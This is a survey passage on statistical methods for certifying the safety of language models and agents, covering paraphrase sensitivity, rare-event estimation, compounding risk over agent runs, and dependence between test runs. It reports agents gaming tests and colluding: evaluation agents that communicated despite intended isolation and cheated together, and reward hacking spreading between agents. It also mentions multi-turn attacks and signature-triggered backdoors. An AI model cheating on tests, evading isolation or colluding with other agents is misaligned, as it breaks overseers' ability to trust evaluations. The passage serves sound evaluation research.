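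Small changes to a prompt can greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around refusals. For one request, rewording raised the estimated probability that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer from 5 × 10^-12 to 1.5 × 10^-3, a factor of 300 million. A proof that a model is safe on one prompt is therefore poor evidence that it is safe on a paraphrase.

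They then used 30% of the reworded requests to forecast the worst case among the other 70%, and the forecasts were close. The test was fairly easy because they split the requests at random, so most requests in the second group had paraphrases in the first. The second group was also only about twice as large as the first.

Testers can also search for rare inputs in stages. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) targets probabilities between 10^-5 and 10^-9 and expresses the probability of a rare event as a product of larger probabilities. The tester scores each input by how close the model comes to failing, then estimates what share of inputs passes a first level, what share of those passes a higher one, and so on. If a tenth of the inputs that reach each of nine levels pass it, the probability of failure is 10^-9, but the tester never has to estimate a probability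 smaller than one in ten. This requires a score that rises gradually as the model gets closer to failing. The score would not do so for a backdoor that opens only for a valid digital signature, because an almost correct signature has no effect.

### Proofs, confidence statements and extrapolations

| Method | Access needed | Main assumptions | Type of result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search (Wadhwa and colleagues) | All token probabilities | A program can detect violations, and they are permanent | Proof of upper and lower bounds for one prompt |
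| Steered tree search (Nazeri and colleagues) | Token probabilities and internal activity | The same | Proof of a lower bound on harm for one prompt |
| Direct sampling with exact intervals | Responses only | Independent trials and a correct judge | Confidence statement |
| Importance sampling (Angell and colleagues) | The model's weights | The second model often produces every important form of the failure | Estimate without a guaranteed margin of error |
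| Extreme-value forecast (Jones and colleagues) | Elicitation probabilities | The scores follow a straight line, and use resembles the test | Extrapolation |

The proofs need the most access. A company can run tree search on its own model, but an outside tester who sees only the responses cannot. They also need a property that a program can check on every partial text. For toxic text, Wadhwa and colleagues used a trained classifier and counted a response as a violation as soon as the classifier flagged its beginning. A response that quotes toxic text and then condemns it can therefore count as toxic.

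Proofs about a single prompt have the advantage of not depending on what other users ask, but they do depend on the model's settings. In one of Nazeri and colleagues' experiments, the proved lower bound ranged from 4 × 10^-19 to 6 × 10^-7 depending on the temperature, so a developer who changes the temperature needs a new proof.

When a tester combines methods, the result is only as strong as the weakest one. Wadhwa and colleagues' claim about adversarial prefixes includes 50 proofs, but it is a confidence statement because they drew the prefixes at random. If an attacker chooses the prefixes instead, the percentage in the claim no longer applies. Angell and colleagues' forecasts use exact token probabilities, but they extrapolate from estimates, and an error in the estimate for a single high-scoring prompt can change the whole forecast.

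## Do guarantees for single outputs carry over to agents?

An agent can take hundreds of actions in one run, and each of them is an opportunity to fail. If each action fails with probability $p$, independently of the others, the probability of at least one failure in $k$ actions is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If each action has a 0.1% chance of failure, independent of the others, the chance of at least one failure is 9.5% over 100 actions and 63% over 1,000. The top grade on the AILuminate benchmark allows failures in just under 0.1% of responses, so an agent with that failure rate per action could still fail at least once in most runs of 1,000 actions.

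To keep the risk of failure in a 1,000-action run to 0.1%, the agent can fail on only about one action in a million. Showing this by testing takes about three million actions without a failure, the same number as in 3,000 complete runs. Testing actions one by one therefore takes as many actions as testing complete runs.

If the failures are not independent, the tester can rely only on the union bound, under which the probability of at least one failure is at most the sum of the separate probabilities. For 100 actions, each with a 0.1% chance of failure, the sum is 10%. The true probability could be anywhere from 0.1%, if all the failures occur in the same runs, to 10%, if no run contains more than one. For 1,000 actions the sum is 100%, so the bound is uninformative.

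### Each action changes the next input

An agent's failures are rarely independent, because each action changes what the agent sees next. If the agent opens the wrong folder, it reads the wrong files and may send them to the wrong person.

Suppose an agent that understands its task has a 0.1% chance of a safety failure on each step. It also has a 1% chance per step of misunderstanding something, which has no effect on that step but raises the chance of a failure on every later step to 5%. A tester who examines only steps without an earlier misunderstanding will measure a failure rate of 0.1% per step and predict that 9.5% of 100-step runs will contain a failure, when 59% actually will.

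The union bound still holds if the tester measures each step's failure rate in complete runs, because those rates include the effects of earlier mistakes. It does not hold for rates measured on isolated steps with hand-picked inputs.

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark suggesting that agents' actions can be much less safe than their words. None of the 16 agents tested scored above 60% for overall safety. Their score for content safety was 68%, but for behavioural safety it was only 30%.

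### Three layers of checks

Bensalem and colleagues propose three separate layers of checks, each with a contract. A contract consists of an assumption about what the layer receives and a guarantee that holds with a certain probability when the assumption is true. In their example, a carer asks a care-home robot to visit three rooms, bring water if needed and leave resting residents alone.

- The user layer checks the plan before the robot moves. It rejects a plan to enter a room during rest hours.
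- The operational layer checks the surroundings. It blocks a visit to a room where a medical procedure is under way.
- The functional layer controls the movement itself. It stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor.

Each layer's guarantee supplies the assumption that the next layer needs. The probability that all three guarantees hold is then

$$P(\text{safe}) = p_U \times p_{O \mid U} \times p_{F \mid OU},$$

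where $p_U$ is the probability that the user layer's guarantee holds, $p_{O \mid U}$ is the probability that the operational layer's guarantee holds when the user layer's does, and $p_{F \mid OU}$ is the probability that the functional layer's guarantee holds when both of the others do. The formula is exact and doesn't require independence. With illustrative values of 95%, 94% and 96%, the robot is safe on 85.7% of runs. A tester who knew only the layers' separate success rates, which the example sets at 95%, 90% and 92%, could use the union bound to conclude that the robot is safe on at least 77%.

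The paper also gives a formula for testers who know how often each pair of layers fails together. It subtracts the three layers' failure rates from 1 and adds back the three joint rates. The result is an upper bound on safety, not a lower bound as the paper claims, because a run on which all three layers fail is subtracted three times and added back three times, and so is counted as safe. In the paper's own example, the formula gives 83.0%, while the exact calculation from the same joint rates gives 82.6%.

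Three factors are easier to handle than 1,000, but the length of the run still matters. The functional layer has to prevent every collision throughout the run, so its success rate will usually fall as runs get longer. Bensalem and colleagues also acknowledge that standard statistical methods cannot estimate these probabilities from the steps of a run, because each step depends on earlier ones. They describe their formulas as a target for certification, not yet as usable certificates.

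### Auditing a chain of decisions

*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) measured the failure risk of a two-stage agent. The agent first sorts network traffic into five categories, such as normal traffic or a denial-of-service attack, and then picks one of four variants of the attack. Each stage uses split conformal prediction to report a set of labels, and the run fails if either set omits the correct one. Each stage may omit the correct label up to 5% of the time, so the union bound allows up to 10% of runs to fail. Across six language models and two collections of traffic, an average of 7.3% of runs failed.

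For two stages, the risk that at least one fails depends only on each stage's failure rate and how often both fail. If each fails on 5% of runs and both fail on 1.7%, at least one fails on 5% + 5% − 1.7% = 8.3% of runs.

With three stages, knowing how often each pair fails together is no longer enough. Li proves this with two systems that look identical to a tester who compares stages two at a time.

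| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| No stage fails | 27% | 4% |
| Exactly one stage fails | 0% | 69% |
| Exactly two stages fail | 69% | 0% |
| All three stages fail | 4% | 27% |
| Failure rate of each stage | 50% | 50% |
| Rate at which any given pair fails together | 27% | 27% |
| **At least one stage fails** | **73%** | **96%** |

More data on pairs would not help, because the pairwise rates in the table are already exact. The tester can still get a valid upper bound by adding the three failure rates and subtracting the overlaps for only two of the pairs, for example the first stage with the second and the second with the third. This gives 150% − 27% − 27% = 96%, which is the true risk of system B. The bound also works for a longer chain of $K$ stages if the tester subtracts $K-1$ overlaps that link all the stages without forming a loop.

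A tester who can observe complete runs doesn't need any of this. Li recorded whether each run failed at either stage and computed an exact upper bound, which averaged 8.6% at 95% confidence. Combining separate bounds for the two stages and their overlap gave 9.9%. Both audits used 3,500 runs on one collection of traffic and 1,376 on the other. With about a tenth as many runs, the direct bound was 12.4%, worse than the 10% from the union bound. (The 10% is an average over possible calibration samples, while the audits apply to the particular systems that Li tested.)

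Li's results also cast doubt on using different language models in different layers, a common way to make failures more independent. Bensalem and colleagues suggest this approach, although they expect some correlation to remain. On one of Li's collections, the correlation between failures at the two stages was 0.51 whether the stages used the same model or different ones, apparently because some inputs were hard for every model. On the other collection, there was almost no correlation in either case.

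The guarantee failed when the environment changed. When Li calibrated the first stage on one collection and used it on the other, its sets missed the correct label every time for all six models, whichever collection was used for calibration. In one case the model's top choice was still right for 78% of inputs, but its confidence was too low to pass the threshold, so the system reported an empty set, which an operator would at least notice.

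These experiments involve dependence but no feedback, because the traffic stays the same whatever labels the agent picks. An agent that blocked connections or shut down servers would change its own later inputs.

### Conversations with many turns

A conversation does involve feedback, since an attacker can read each reply before writing the next message. Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, try to guarantee that a chatbot stays safe for $k$ turns. They start with $\underline{p}$, the lowest probability that it stays safe for one more turn, across every safe point a conversation could reach and every attack they allow. Because $\underline{p}$ holds whatever safe turns came before, the tester can multiply it across turns even though the turns depend on each other. The chance of staying safe for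 all $k$ turns is therefore at least $\underline{p}^k$. If $\underline{p}$ is 95%, the guaranteed chance is about 60% for ten turns and about 8% for 50.

To improve on this, they use embeddings to measure how far a conversation is from the nearest unsafe one, and call this distance the safety margin. A chatbot has "safety persistence" if, on every turn, it has a probability of at least $\beta$ of staying safe and keeping at least a fixed share of its margin. The chance of staying safe for $k$ turns is then at least $\beta^k$, which would be a better guarantee if $\beta$ were greater than $\underline{p}$.

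By the paper's definitions, however, $\beta$ cannot exceed $\underline{p}$, because staying safe while keeping the margin is at most as likely as staying safe alone, and both figures cover the same worst case. For the small model LLaMA-2, the paper reports 0.79 for $\beta$ and 0.78 for $\underline{p}$, so the apparent gain must come from how the researchers estimated them. They used only 100 samples for each group of similar conversations, and random samples can easily miss the worst case.

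The full method also uses separate safety rates for each group of conversations. The table compares its results with $\underline{p}^k$ and with a simulated attack that moves gradually from harmless questions to a harmful request.

| Model | Turns | Guarantee from $\underline{p}^k$ | Guarantee from the full method | Conversations that stayed safe under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 44% | 55% | 78% |
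| GPT-4o | 10 | 20% | 32% | 62% |
| LLaMA-2 | 5 | 29% | 36% | 55% |
| LLaMA-2 | 10 | 8% | 13% | 38% |
| LLaMA-2 | 20 | 1% | 2% | 22% |

The guarantees cover only attackers who change up to five characters of an expected message, so they don't formally apply to the attack in the last column. Even if they did, a 32% chance of staying safe for ten turns would satisfy few developers. Liu and colleagues also prove that no method can give a better guarantee in general, because if each turn is independently safe with probability $p$, the chance of $k$ safe turns is exactly $p^k$. A better guarantee requires an assumption about the particular system.

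### Counting a whole run as one trial

The simplest solution is to let the agent finish and have the judge give one verdict on the complete run, instead of combining steps. Each run then counts as a single pass-or-fail trial, however many steps it contains and however strongly they depend on each other. Only the runs have to be independent. The zero-failure bound applies as before, so after 2,995 runs without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that at most 0.1% of runs contain one. Bensalem and colleagues could estimate their probabilities the same way, with one verdict per layer for each run.

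The disadvantage is how long the testing takes. If a run lasts eight hours, 2,995 runs take about 24,000 agent-hours, which is 2.7 years for one agent or ten days for 100 agents working in parallel. Ruling out a failure rate of 0.01% would take ten times as long.

Somebody also has to judge the runs. At an hour each, that would take one person about a year and a half of full-time work. Many runs would need longer, since METR (2026) reports that agents can complete some tasks that would take people weeks. Reading only the final result is quicker, but the judge may miss that an agent deleted a file and later restored it.

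The bound also covers only runs like those in the test. It doesn't extend to an agent that works for a week without a restart, because mistakes can build up over a longer run. It doesn't extend to new environments either. Suppose a tester spreads 3,000 runs over 30 simulated offices, and whether the agent fails depends entirely on the office. The test then contains only 30 independent trials, and the upper bound is 9.5% instead of 0.1%.

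### When runs influence one another

Li warns that adding overlapping test sets together overcounts trials. The study split the same pool of data at random five times, so combining its five test sets would have counted many inputs several times.

Agents can also make their runs dependent by communicating. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in a cybersecurity evaluation and meant to isolate them from each other. In a report for METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of the agents had communicated, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. Many worked together on ways to cheat the evaluation. Their runs were therefore not independent, and anyone who assumed the isolation worked would have overestimated how much the results showed.

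The investigation also shows how hard it is to judge long runs. The investigators had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

Communication can change how often agents fail as well as how independent their failures are. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade code written just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

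In the main experiments, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents who saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat then cheated themselves, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Cheating was less common when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who saw these cheats in the record still cheated.

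Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Each agent could see six neighbours' work. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds when honest agents posted no warnings. Warnings kept it at 12%. No agent cheated on a second problem.

Testing agents one at a time would have measured the 7% accurately but given no reason to expect the 94%. In a team, an agent's inputs include the other agents' work, so tests on isolated agents use the wrong input distribution. Vaid recommends that evaluations let agents see each other's graded work.

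The size of the effect depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. If those cases were independent, its cheating rate in that situation is below 3.5% at 95% confidence. All the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts.

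Statisticians have a standard formula for the effect of such dependence. If $n$ runs come in groups of $m$, and the correlation between the outcomes of two runs in the same group is $\rho$, they contain about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent runs. Suppose a tester carries out 3,000 runs in groups of 100 with a correlation of 0.5, and none of them fails. They count as 3,000/50.5, or about 59, independent runs, so the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to roughly 5%.

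A simple model gives the same result. Suppose cheating breaks out in 9.5% of groups, and about half the agents in those groups cheat. The overall failure rate is about 5%, but a test of 30 groups has a 5% chance of including no outbreak. This is about the worst case for a correlation of 0.5. Other patterns with the same correlation would give a bound as low as 0.2%, but a tester who has seen no failures can't tell which pattern applies.

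The tester can avoid guessing the correlation by counting each group of agents as one trial, just as a whole run, rather than each step, counted as one trial. If 12 independent networks of 256 agents each had no failures, the upper bound on the share of networks with at least one failure would be 22%. Treating all 3,072 agents as independent would give an upper bound of 0.1% per agent, which would be far too optimistic if failures spread between agents.

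### How much the number of possible actions matters

None of these losses comes directly from the size of the action space. At a failure rate of 0.1% per message, a filter that can only allow or block each message has a 63% chance of at least one failure in 1,000 messages, the same as an agent that writes free text. In the examples above, length raised the risk from 0.1% to 9.5%, feedback raised it from 9.5% to 59%, and dependence between runs raised the upper bound from 0.1% to 5%. None of these calculations uses the number of possible actions. Li's first stage chose from only five labels, and its guarantee still failed in a new environment.

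A large action space makes these problems harder to control. An agent that can write and run code can get into situations that no test environment includes, and the judge has more kinds of behaviour to recognise. The agent also has more ways to influence other agents. A permission layer can block some of these ways, but a short list of permitted tools does not guarantee isolation. OpenAI's agents, for example, communicated through a shared service they were allowed to use to install software.
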